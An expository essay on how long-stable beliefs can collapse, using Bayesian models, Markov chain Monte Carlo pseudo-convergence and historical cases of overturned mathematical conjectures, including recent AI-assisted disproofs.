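As Avigad and colleagues explain, a trajectory converges exactly when it is metastable. If it converges, it is quiet from some point onwards, so it contains quiet stretches of every length. If it doesn't converge, then for some margin another large move always follows. We could then choose g(n) late enough to include the next large move after n, and no stretch from n to g(n) would be quiet.

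The two descriptions are equivalent, but showing that a belief has settled would require examining its whole infinite future, and in general "no finite test" can do that. One can look for a quiet stretch from n to g(n) by following the trajectory and trying one n after another, and this search is sure to succeed if the belief converges.

Avigad and Rute use a counting argument to show how far one may have to look for a period without large moves. If a trajectory makes at most k large moves and we divide time into k + 1 consecutive windows, at least one window must have no large move, because otherwise there would be at least k + 1 large moves. This holds however long the windows are.

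Suppose k = 3 and each window's end time is ten times its start time. The table shows three invented trajectories, each with exactly three large moves.

| Trajectory | Years 1–10 | Years 10–100 | Years 100–1,000 | Years 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | three moves | quiet | quiet | quiet |
| Long pause | one move | one move | quiet | one move |
| Settles late | quiet | one move | one move | one move |

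Each row has a quiet window, as the argument requires, but in the second and third rows the only quiet window comes before the last move. This happens whenever the last of the three moves falls in the last window, because any quiet window must then be earlier. The argument guarantees a long quiet stretch but doesn't show whether it comes before or after the last change of mind.

In the second row, an observer in the year 1,000 has seen two large moves followed by nine hundred years of calm. Even knowing that there can be at most three moves, this observer can't rule out one more. An observer in the first row who knows the same limit can be sure that her belief has made its last move, because she has counted three. She has also seen a longer calm by then, but she couldn't be sure from that alone.

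Longer windows don't help. If each window lasted a million times longer than all the time before it, the same table would describe the possibilities. A belief may therefore stay still for a million times as long as its previous history and then move again. The cap on the number of moves allows such late moves, though they may be unlikely.

### Can she at least be confident?

A reasoner who can't prove she has changed her mind for the last time might still be right to think it highly probable. In 2020, four years before the proof, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that S(5) was 47,176,870 because nobody had found a longer-running five-state machine in thirty years.

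But the search for six-state machines shows how badly the same reasoning can fail. According to the bbchallenge wiki, a six-state record from June 2010 stood for almost twelve years, until searchers set five new ones in May 2022. The last of these was a power tower of more than fifteen tens, whereas the 2010 record had 36,535 digits. Three years later, a contributor broke the record again and, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reported, beat the new bound nine days after that.

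What a long silence shows depends on whether the search would have found something if there had been something to find. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. If a reasoner has found the last consideration, further silence is certain. If she hasn't, silence has only some probability m, the chance that her search misses whatever is left. So

odds of having finished after the silence = odds before / m.

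Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reasoner starts with even odds that no consideration remains that would change her mind. If her search had only a 5% chance of missing such a consideration, finding nothing raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 0.95. If it had a 90% chance of missing one, finding nothing raises the probability only to about 0.53. The number of years she has searched matters only insofar as it affects the chance that she would miss a remaining consideration.

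This helps to explain the difference between the two busy beaver searches. A modern computer can easily run a five-state machine for far more than 47 million steps, so a search had a good chance of finding any machine that ran somewhat longer than the record. The six-state champions of 2022 and 2025 run for far too long to simulate step by step. To discover that they halt, searchers needed programs that could prove general rules about a machine's behaviour and skip vast numbers of steps. Until someone had such a program, m was close to 1 for these machines, and years without a new record were little evidence against their existence.

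Ideally, m would come from a frequency. Some exact share of the n-state machines still running after t steps will eventually halt, and a reasoner who knew this share could use it as her probability that a randomly chosen one of them will halt. But no program can calculate the share for every n and t. The share first reaches zero when t is S(n), so such a program could also compute S(n) for every n, which is impossible. She has to estimate the share from machines that people have already settled, which are likely to be the easier ones, or use a statistical model of waiting times, which adds its own assumptions.

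She can also look at how the particular question works. The bbchallenge wiki lists about twenty Cryptids, which are six-state machines or families of machines whose halting depends on number-theoretic problems that nobody knows how to solve. Contributors have run all the undecided six-state machines for at least ten trillion steps without seeing one halt. Someone who went only by these runs would probably guess that none of the Cryptids will ever halt.

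The people who study these machines estimate whether each one will ever halt by using probabilistic arguments, which treat the numbers a machine produces as if they were random. They call nine of the listed machines "probviously" (a blend of "probably" and "obviously") non-halting, and ten machines or families "probviously" halting. They give one other machine a 2/5 chance of halting and a 3/5 chance of falling into a repeating pattern.

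These probabilities are better founded than any based only on a machine's not having halted yet, because they rest on what each machine does. They still depend on the assumption that the machine's numbers behave like random ones, which nobody has proved. If such an argument implies that a machine will halt only after a tower of powers of ten steps, another ten trillion steps without halting provide almost no evidence for or against the argument, because they are almost equally likely whether it is right or wrong.

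## What processes produce a long stable belief that later collapses?

At least four processes can produce false convergence. They differ in how long the belief tends to stay stable, how far it then falls, and whether it remains at the new level.

### A rare decisive consideration

In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and has three prime factors, while 10 is 2 × 5 and has two. According to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011), the numerical evidence consisted of calculations up to 1,500. C. Brian Haselgrove announced a disproof in 1958, and Tanaka later showed that the conjecture first fails at 906,150,257.

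Imagine someone who starts at 0.5 and checks the conjecture one number at a time. Suppose she thinks a false conjecture would pass every check up to N with probability 1/(1 + log₁₀ N). It would then have a 1 in 4 chance of lasting to a thousand and a 1 in 7 chance of lasting to a million. By Bayes' theorem, her belief after reaching N without a failure is

(1 + log₁₀ N) / (2 + log₁₀ N).

This gives a belief of 0.81 at 1,500, 0.875 at a million and 0.909 just before the failure, when it drops to 0. Between a million and the failure, she makes about 905 million checks and her belief rises by only 0.03, so most people would call it settled. At a hundred million, she put the chance of a failure before a billion at about 1%, but a failure did occur in that range.

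Her belief rises so slowly because of the survival chance she assumed. To halve the odds that the conjecture is false, she has to extend her check from N to 10N². To reach a belief of 0.99, she would have to check every number up to 10⁹⁸, more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

With a thinner tail, silence is worth far more. Take another invented reasoner, who wonders whether any consideration will ever reverse her present opinion. She starts with even odds that no such consideration exists. If one does exist, she thinks the chance of not meeting it in T hours of thought is 1/(1 + T). After 99 quiet hours, the chance of any later reversal is

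(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. Half of that falls in the next 99 hours. For her, doubling the time spent thinking roughly halves the remaining risk.

The two reasoners use the same formula and start with even odds. They differ only in whether they assume a false view's chance of surviving depends on the amount of effort or on its logarithm. Both assumptions allow a belief to have been stable so far, and they differ most over how likely it is to collapse later. So how strongly stability supports a belief depends largely on the assumed tail, and stability alone is a poor guide to which tail is right.

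Theory can sometimes give a better estimate than a guessed tail. Before Haselgrove's disproof, the mathematician A. E. Ingham had shown that Pólya's conjecture would require a strange coincidence in the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. The imaginary parts of some of the function's zeros, multiplied by suitable whole numbers, would have to add up to exactly zero. A reasoner who gives that coincidence a probability of 0.05 can't give the conjecture more than 0.05, however many numbers it has passed. *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* accordingly describes the disproof as "no major surprise", though it would have greatly surprised someone who only counted successes.

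### When every hypothesis is false

The person checking Pólya's conjecture had hypotheses that included the truth. A reasoner whose hypotheses are all false can be far more confident than she was and still have to change her mind repeatedly.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions, the belief of a Bayesian whose hypotheses leave out the truth ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating*, describes these as the "best available approximations" to the truth. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how good an approximation is by the average amount per observation, on a logarithmic scale, by which the evidence favours the truth over the hypothesis. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian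 Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer families of hypotheses.

If one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the rest, the reasoner settles on it. If several are tied for closest, the reasoner's belief need not converge in any sense, as Berk showed by example.

A coin is enough to show how this works. The coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time. Heads is twice as probable on the second hypothesis as on the first, so each head doubles the odds of "two thirds" and each tail halves them. If she starts with even odds, then

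odds of "two thirds" = 2^(heads − tails).

When heads is ahead by 7, the odds are 128 to 1 and her belief is above 0.99. With a fair coin, the lead is a random walk, typically about √n from zero in either direction after n tosses. A lead of 100 is therefore typical after 10,000 tosses, and it puts her odds at about 10³⁰ to 1. The chance that her belief is between 0.01 and 0.99 is only about 6% after 10,000 tosses and about 0.6% after a million.

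But the lead returns to zero infinitely often, so her belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false hypothesis and near-certainty in the other, and spends hardly any time in between.

Intuition suggests that the swings should be frequent, since the coin is fair. They aren't. According to Ackelsberg (2018), in *What is the Arcsine Law?*, the chance that heads leads for less than a fraction x of a long game approaches

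(2/π) arcsin √x.

In a long coin-tossing game, heads has about a 25% chance of leading for at most 15% of the time. The same is true of tails, so in just over half of long games one side leads for at least 85% of the time. Futility Closet's *The Paradox of Goals* (2015) quotes the mathematician William Feller, who found that in 20,000 tosses a given player is 88 times more likely to lead throughout than the two players are to lead for 10,000 tosses each. The most probable number of lead changes is zero, however long the game.

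The same law describes when the last tie occurred. Half of all long games have no tie in their second half, and about one in seven have none after the first 5%. That is roughly the chance that the reasoner reaches toss 10,000 without having been at even odds since about toss 500. Continuing doesn't prevent this, because the plateaus lengthen in proportion to the time already spent. If heads leads by 100, there is an even chance that the next tie is more than about 22,000 tosses away.

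When heads leads by 7, she puts the chance of ever returning to even odds at 1.6%, exactly the maximum under Davis's formula. The true chance is 100%, because the coin is fair and both hypotheses behind her forecast are wrong.

She could find out by checking how well her favourite hypothesis fits the data, instead of comparing it with its rival. If heads lead by 100 after 10,000 tosses, there have been 5,050 heads, whereas "two thirds" predicts about 6,667. That is a terrible fit, and she is almost certain of "two thirds" only because "one third" fits slightly worse.

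The blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) describes a reasoner who starts with the right forecast. Half of the measurements scatter around −1 and half around +1. She thinks they all scatter around just one of these values and gives each a probability of one half, so her prediction for the first measurement is exactly right. As the data accumulate, she becomes nearly certain of −1, then of +1, then of −1 again, and her predictions get worse. The post acknowledges that a sensible statistician would check the fitted model against the data and see the problem, but points out that this check isn't part of formal Bayesian inference.

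This can happen even when the hypotheses are less crude. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Autzen (2017) considers a reasoner who is trying to tell whether a coin favours heads or tails, and who allows for any bias above some minimum size. If the coin is fair, after a large number of tosses she is almost certain of one answer or the other, with equal chance. If she also allows for arbitrarily small biases, her degree of belief that the coin favours heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 10% chance that it is above 0.9. Autzen argues that a good method should end up at one half, since the two answers are equally far from the truth. These results describe her belief at a single late date, and if the tossing continues she will change sides again.

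Biologists have met this problem when reconstructing the evolutionary tree of a group of species from DNA. They use simplified models of how DNA changes, and with large data sets the Bayesian method often gives some tree an implausibly high probability. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, trace this to comparisons between models that are nearly equally wrong. They found that if one model is slightly less wrong, the method eventually selects it, but may become overconfident before it becomes reliable.

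The coin example shows how long a reasoner can take to settle on a final belief. Suppose the coin really lands heads 51% of the time, so "two thirds" is slightly closer to the truth than "one third". After 1,000 tosses, there is still about a 20% chance that the reasoner is more than 99% sure of "one third". After 10,000 tosses, the chance is about 2%. Such confidence in "one third" is false convergence, and the hypothesis she eventually settles on for good, "two thirds", is also wrong.

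The same thing can happen when someone deliberates about a yes/no question, even though one of the two answers has to be true. She attaches to each answer an assumption about the arguments she will meet, for example that if the answer is "yes", about two thirds of the good arguments will favour "yes". These assumptions can be false whichever answer is right. On a question that clever people on both sides have worked on for decades, the supply of good arguments may depend more on how many people are looking for them than on the truth. If arguments for and against turn up equally often, and she doubles or halves her odds with each one, her odds will behave like those of the person watching the coin.

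*Deceptive Credences* would class her belief as both "intermittently veridical" and "intermittently deceptive", because it comes arbitrarily close to certainty in the truth infinitely often, and does the same for the falsehood. The paper ranks this as less bad than settling on a falsehood. That is probably right, though it may not help people who consult her while she is nearly certain of the falsehood.

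The comparison with a coin assumes that later arguments are as strong as earlier ones. If the nth argument multiplies or divides the odds by only 2^(1/n), the belief settles, typically at odds within a factor of two or three of where it began. If the factor shrinks more slowly, as 2^(1/√n), the belief never settles. It settles exactly when the squares of the exponents have a finite sum. Balanced arguments therefore lead to a stable, moderate opinion only if they weaken fast enough. If someone gives every restatement of an old argument its full weight, their belief can keep shifting widely long after there are no new arguments.

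### A search that stays in one region

A third kind of misleading stability occurs regularly in statistical computing. Even when the evidence is fixed, statisticians often can't calculate the probability it supports, so they estimate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. In this method, a program moves at random from one possibility to another, under rules that make the time it spends on each proportional to its probability in the long run. The share of time it has spent so far on possibilities where the answer is "yes" is the estimate of the probability of "yes". No evidence arrives while the program runs, so this is a static world, and the changing estimate is a belief trajectory.

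The rules guarantee the right shares only in the long run. If the possibilities form separate regions with few routes between them, the program may explore one region thoroughly before it reaches another. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, calls this pseudo-convergence. The estimate appears to have settled, but it has settled only on the answer for the region where the program started.

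In an invented example, there are two regions with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Within the first region the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, and within the second with probability 0.2. The right overall probability is therefore

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41.

A program that starts in the first region has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving it at each step. After 100,000 steps, the chance that it has never left is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. Each run that hasn't left gives an estimate close to 0.9. That estimate fluctuates less as the run continues, so the wrong answer looks increasingly precise.

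On average the program leaves the first region after a million steps. If it leaves at exactly that point and stays in the second region, its estimate falls to 0.55 at two million steps and reaches 0.41 at about 3.3 million. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden drop when Pólya's conjecture failed, because the program averages over its whole history. A person who suddenly entered a new region of argument might give up the old opinion much faster.

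The number of steps also overstates how much the program has searched, because each possibility is usually close to the one before. In one of Geyer's examples, which has no separate regions, 10,000 steps give only about as much information as 50 independent samples.

A long deliberation might resemble his cautionary tales. He writes that people who use the method on complicated problems can describe programs that appeared to be converging until, after weeks of running, they reached a new part of the space "and the distribution changed radically". Nothing in the earlier output would have revealed this, so someone who knows only the output of such a program can always be fooled.

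Human thought probably has some of the same structure. People tend to find their next argument near their last one, and a group with shared training may spend decades refining positions that rest on the same assumptions. A long series of small improvements then indicates that they have explored one region well, but not how much of the question lies outside it. This is only an analogy, since nobody has a map of the possible arguments or their weights, but it explains how a group can work hard and honestly for a long time without learning much about whether its conclusion will last.

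### A hypothesis nobody had thought of

The program's rules at least allow it to reach every region, but a person may not have the relevant hypothesis. As Autzen notes, Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from zero, and a hypothesis that nobody has thought of doesn't even have a probability. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such hypotheses unconceived alternatives, and argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their existing evidence would have supported.

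Suppose a scientist knows of two theories and gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.05. She has felt this way for twenty years. A colleague then suggests a third theory. Before considering how well it fits the evidence, she gives it 2% and reduces the other two in proportion. She then works out that the third theory makes the old evidence 500 times as probable as her two old theories did between them. The odds of the new theory become

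0.02/0.98 × 500 ≈ 10.2,

a probability of 91%. Her belief in the first theory falls from 0.95 to about 0.08. All the evidence is twenty years old.

Davis's formula would put the chance of such a fall at no more than about 5%, but it doesn't cover ideas she had never imagined. The Pólya checker knew what a counterexample would look like and could estimate how long one might take to appear. Without some idea of what a theory is, nobody can estimate in the same way how long it will take to think of it.

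Her decision to reduce the probabilities of the old theories in proportion follows a rule that the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed for cases of growing awareness. When a new possibility comes to light, the probabilities of the old ones keep their ratio, here 19 to 1. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have objected that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to one another. A detective might favour the butler over the gardener by 19 to 1 because a witness saw the butler running from the house. Then it occurs to her that he could have been running for the last train. This removes most of her reason for preferring the butler, even though it adds no new suspect, so she shouldn't keep the old ratio.

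A cautious scientist might have reserved 2% of her probability for "some theory I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. This stops her from becoming certain of her known theories. But she can't properly update the catch-all's probability, because she can't say how probable it makes the evidence without knowing which theories it contains.

The reserve also doesn't determine how she should react when the new theory arrives. If she gives the theory the whole 2%, it ends up at 91%, as above. If she thinks the reserve had to cover many possible theories and gives this one only a hundredth of it, the theory ends up at about 9%, assuming the others fit the evidence as well as her old theories did. She has to choose after hearing the theory, and its inventor had already seen the evidence and could shape the theory to fit it. A sceptic can therefore often resist the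 collapse without making an obvious mistake in the arithmetic. I doubt there is a neutral way to decide how much of the reserve a new theory deserves.

A new idea can also overturn a belief without being a rival theory. Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes a hiker who has been adjusting her route by compass and then notices that the magnet has come loose. All her earlier readings become worthless at once, even though no better reading has outweighed them. If she started at even odds and ten readings each doubled her odds that the hut lay to the north, she had reached 1,024 to 1 and is now back at even odds. Bostrom calls an idea a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts.

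Such considerations can form long sequences that point in alternate directions, which he calls deliberation ladders. One of his examples is whether to vote. A person should vote to help the better candidate win. A single vote almost never matters, which is a reason not to bother, but millions of lives may depend on the result, which is a reason to vote after all. Then again, a close election suggests that voters can hardly tell the candidates apart, and so on for about ten steps. He stops there because he has run out of steam, and he sees no reason to think the ladder ends there. Someone who saw only the last step could easily think the reasoning had converged.

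A simple model shows what the latest step of such a ladder is worth. Suppose that every new consideration reverses the verdict, and that after each one there is a fixed chance s that it was the last. The present verdict matches the final one if there are 0, 2, 4 or any other even number of steps to come, which has a probability of

1/(2 − s).

This is 0.91 if s is 0.9, but only 0.53 if s is 0.1, which is barely better than a coin toss, however convincing the latest argument seems on its own. Bostrom informally gives similar advice, that people who keep discovering crucial considerations should respond to a new one, but by less than it first seems to call for.

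He suspects that ladders are more common on some questions than on others. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and learned from the results, so few basic surprises remain. Ideas about how to do the most good over billions of years have not been tested this way. If he is right, a stable opinion deserves more trust where people have had a lot of feedback, and less in a static world, where deliberation gets none.

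### Tests for false convergence

Someone who suspects that a belief has settled too early can restart the deliberation from an opposed view. In the two-region example, a run that starts in the first region gives an estimate of 0.9, while one that starts in the second gives an estimate near 0.2. Each run looks settled on its own, and only the gap between them shows that something is wrong. *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches* argues for using several runs for this reason. The key check is to compare the variation within runs with the variation between runs, which requires more than one run.

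Geyer thinks the test can be "worse than useless". It works if at least one run starts in each region where the program could get stuck, but someone who doesn't know the regions can't ensure this. If all ten runs start in the first region, most or all of them will give an estimate of about 0.9 after 100,000 steps, and that agreement will be more persuasive than a single run's estimate. Geyer prefers one very long run and suggests, only slightly facetiously, starting it when a paper is submitted to a journal and stopping it when the referees reply.

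In this example, one run of a million steps has a 63% chance of discovering the second region, and so do ten runs of 100,000 steps taken together. But the long run has the advantage if reaching the second region takes at least 200,000 steps, because none of the short runs can get there. Similarly, ten short debates may never reach an argument that takes a year to develop.

Restarts don't help with false hypotheses if everyone hears the same considerations. Suppose two people assign probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 to the hypothesis that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time. If they watch the same flips, both will be almost certain of it once heads leads by 100. An outsider would see the former opponents agree, and later see both change their minds.

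Separate searches are better at exposing the error in this case. If ten reasoners each toss the fair coin 10,000 times independently, most will become certain of an answer, but they will split about evenly between the two. The chance that all ten favour the same side is about 1 in 500. Wide disagreement among confident people who worked independently is therefore a sign that their shared assumptions are wrong.

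Many people can also search separately for a rare consideration or an unconceived hypothesis, but their searches are rarely as independent as they seem. Suppose a decisive consideration exists, with a 50% chance that current methods can find it. If they can, each searcher using them has a 50% chance of finding it, so each misses it with probability 0.75 overall. If these failures were independent, ten searchers would all miss it only 5.6% of the time. They actually all miss it just over half the time, because they all use current methods and those methods may be unable to find it. Someone who began with even odds that nothing was left to find, and wrongly treated the ten failures as independent, would raise that probability to 0.95 instead of 0.67.

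An easier check is to compare the favoured view with the considerations themselves, as the coin watcher could have done by counting heads. In a debate, the reasoner can ask what the arguments would look like if the favoured answer were true. Suppose "yes" implied that objections would get weaker under scrutiny, but they have stayed as strong as ever. That counts against the reasoner's picture of the debate, even if "yes" is still ahead. The check fails when the favoured view implies nothing definite about the arguments, and it can't reveal a missing hypothesis if the known ones fit fairly well.

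To measure directly how often settled opinions collapse, a reasoner needs a record of her own past reversals, or her field's. The other checks don't provide this. If she held twenty opinions this firmly and later gave up five, she has a reason to doubt the next one, even if she can find nothing wrong with it. This is the only one of these tests that helps her account for ideas she can't yet imagine, because she can count past surprises without predicting the next one.

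But she has to decide which past opinions are similar enough to count, and a field that stops examining its settled opinions will record few reversals whether or not those opinions are true. Short records are also weak evidence. Even if one settled opinion in ten were going to collapse, a list of twenty would contain no collapses about 12% of the time. An opinion that settled only five years ago can't yet count as having survived a process that takes fifty.

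## How often have settled answers to fixed questions been overturned?

Counting past reversals requires questions whose answers stay fixed and eventually become known. Mathematics has many such questions. Measured physical constants also have fixed true values, but new data keep coming in, so they only partly resemble a static world.

### A bad proof of a true theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

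Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, coloured the rest with four colours and put it back. If its neighbours used only three colours, he gave it the fourth. If they used all four, he freed one by, for example, taking a red neighbour, following the chain of red and green countries connected to it, and swapping the two colours along the chain. This works when the country has four neighbours, but with five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which either swap works alone, but making both gives two adjoining countries the same colour.

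Peter Guthrie Tait had published a different proof of the four color theorem in 1880, but it was shown to be wrong in 1891. Someone who had treated the two proofs as independent confirmation would have seen both refuted within about a year. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, and Georges Gonthier confirmed it with a proof assistant in 2005.

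So mathematicians in the 1880s were right that four colours suffice, but their confidence rested on Kempe's argument, which didn't work. To use invented numbers, a mathematician's confidence in the theorem might have gone from 0.99 in 1885 to 0.8 in 1891, and then to nearly 1 after 1976.

### Long runs of agreement

Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that, for cubes and all higher powers, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. He had an argument for cubes and generalised from there. The conjecture stood for 197 years, until Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search in 1966 and found that

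27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. There are about 19 million ways to choose four numbers up to 144, so a person testing one a minute without sleeping might have needed 35 years. Although the counterexample was small, finding it by hand wasn't feasible without a shortcut. Noam Elkies later disproved the conjecture for fourth powers too, this time with the help of theory. Nobody has found a counterexample for sixth powers or higher.

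People can also draw the wrong conclusion from extensive calculation. Gauss estimated the number of primes up to x by the logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and li gives about 78,628. The estimate was slightly too high everywhere in the tables, and many people assumed that it always would be. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often as x grows.

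His proof didn't show where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes proved, assuming the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed), that it happens before roughly 10^10^10^34. Later work lowered that bound, and mathematicians now know of a crossing near 1.397 × 10³¹⁶, which is probably the first, though nobody has proved that. Computation has ruled out any crossing below 10¹⁹. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak estimated in 1994, under some unproved assumptions, that the primes are ahead only about 0.000026% of the time on a logarithmic scale, so someone who sampled numbers at random would almost never see an exception.

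The Mertens conjecture failed in a similar way. Go through the whole numbers up to n, starting with 1 for the number 1 itself. Add 1 for each product of an even number of different primes, subtract 1 for each product of an odd number, and skip any number in which a prime repeats. Call the total M(n). Franz Mertens made a table up to 10,000 in 1897 and conjectured that, for every n above 1,

|M(n)| < √n.

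By 1979 people had checked the Mertens conjecture up to 7.8 billion. Beyond the first couple of hundred numbers, |M(n)|/√n had stayed below 0.6, well short of the value of 1 that would disprove the conjecture. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

Odlyzko and te Riele used the fact that M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function. The ratio gets large when many big waves peak together. They calculated 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places and used a new algorithm to look for a point where the peaks nearly coincide. They showed that the ratio exceeds 1.06 somewhere, but neither they nor anyone since has found a particular n that breaks the Mertens conjecture. The smallest such n lies between 10¹⁶ and about 10 to the power of 7 × 10³⁹.

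Steve Gonek's conjecture about the true growth rate would explain why checking was so uninformative. He suggested that the peaks of the ratio grow like a power of log log log n. The triple logarithm is about 1.3 at 10¹⁶ and only about 4.5 at the upper bound just given. The person who checked Pólya's conjecture one number at a time would have given Mertens's conjecture a probability of 0.94 after reaching 10¹⁶, using the same formula. Specialists were more doubtful well before 1985, because Ingham's 1942 argument about coincidences among the zeros counted against both conjectures.

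### Disproofs since 2024

In 2024 Nikita Gladkov, Igor Pak and Aleksandr Zimin disproved the bunkbed conjecture, which dates from the mid-1980s. It concerns a network and an identical copy stacked above it, joined by posts, with some of the links removed at random. According to the conjecture, a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. The claim seems almost obvious and holds in small examples. Their counterexample has 7,222 points, and they verified it with an ordinary proof.

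In 2025 Mark Brittenham and Susan Hermiller overturned a belief about knots that goes back to the 1930s. A knot's unknotting number is the smallest number of times the string must pass through itself to come undone. The belief was that the unknotting number of two knots tied in one string equals the sum of their separate numbers. Brittenham and Hermiller combined a knot that needs three passes with its mirror image and undid the pair in five passes instead of six. Others can check each step with standard knot software.

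AI systems produced several of the disproofs of 2026. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0 the maximum is below n^(1+ε) for all large enough n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof and discusses why so many people had been wrong.

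Nobody had improved on the grid in eighty years, and a closely related conjecture of Erdős's had turned out to be essentially true, which made for a tempting analogy. Timothy Gowers, one of the contributors, had thought a little about the problem, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the human effort went into proving it. Eighty years without a counterexample is weak evidence that none exists if hardly anyone was looking for one. In the earlier formula for silence, the chance m of missing a counterexample was close to 1.

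Those who did look had a reason to give up. Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form a + bi, and a mathematician can try replacing these with a richer number system. Will Sawin explains that the natural way of doing this gives the same bound as the grid for any fixed system, so there is no apparent reason to try larger ones. The bound improves only with a series of ever more complicated systems, with the points drawn from a region of fixed size. Even then the improvement can be tiny. The explicit exponent in the simplified proof is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, though Sawin has since raised it to 1.014114, according to Senger (2026) in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*.

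The proof has been checked thoroughly. Mathematicians have reworked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line version in Lean, a proof assistant. That version assumes two older theorems without proving them, as does a separate formalization of about 33,000 lines.

The Jacobian conjecture was disproved in July. It concerns maps that turn one point into another using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map undoes the first. This would mean that the first map never sends two different points to the same place.

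According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, mathematicians had proved this for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of dimensions, and up to degree 100 in two dimensions. Several people had also claimed a full proof. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* names Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose proofs contained subtle errors. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude Fable 5, announced this map:

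f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

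The determinant takes longer to check by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the counterexample with a proof assistant within days (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). Van den Essen, who wrote the standard book on the conjecture in 2000, derived it again by simpler means (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). The two-dimensional case remains open, and no known counterexample bears on it directly.

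Other claims have had less scrutiny. Happy Mag's *A layman's guide to the ancient but basic maths problem* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro found a counterexample to the Dinitz-Garg-Goemans conjecture, which concerns the cost of sending each delivery along a single route. The counterexample is a network with seven points and only eight combinations of routes, so people can check it by hand.

OpenAI's claim in October to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis is much harder to assess. The hypothesis is, roughly, that no algorithm can solve a certain basic logic problem much faster than exhaustive search, and computer scientists have long assumed it is true. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company released the output so that experts could start working through it. It would be premature to count this as a reversal. The same article describes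 a team that examined the Lean version of another OpenAI proof and found that it didn't match the accompanying paper. A proof assistant like Lean can certify a formal argument, but someone still has to check that the paper makes the same argument.

### Why the famous cases give no rate

In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and it updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits how long the conjectures stayed open. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 6% chance of being settled in the next ten years, however long it has already been open.

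The curve doesn't measure how often firm beliefs fail, because it counts proofs and disproofs together. The sample may also be skewed. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that especially hard problems may be more notable. A half-life in years also assumes a fairly steady amount of work per year. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September 2026, so the old curve is probably a poor guide to the next decade.

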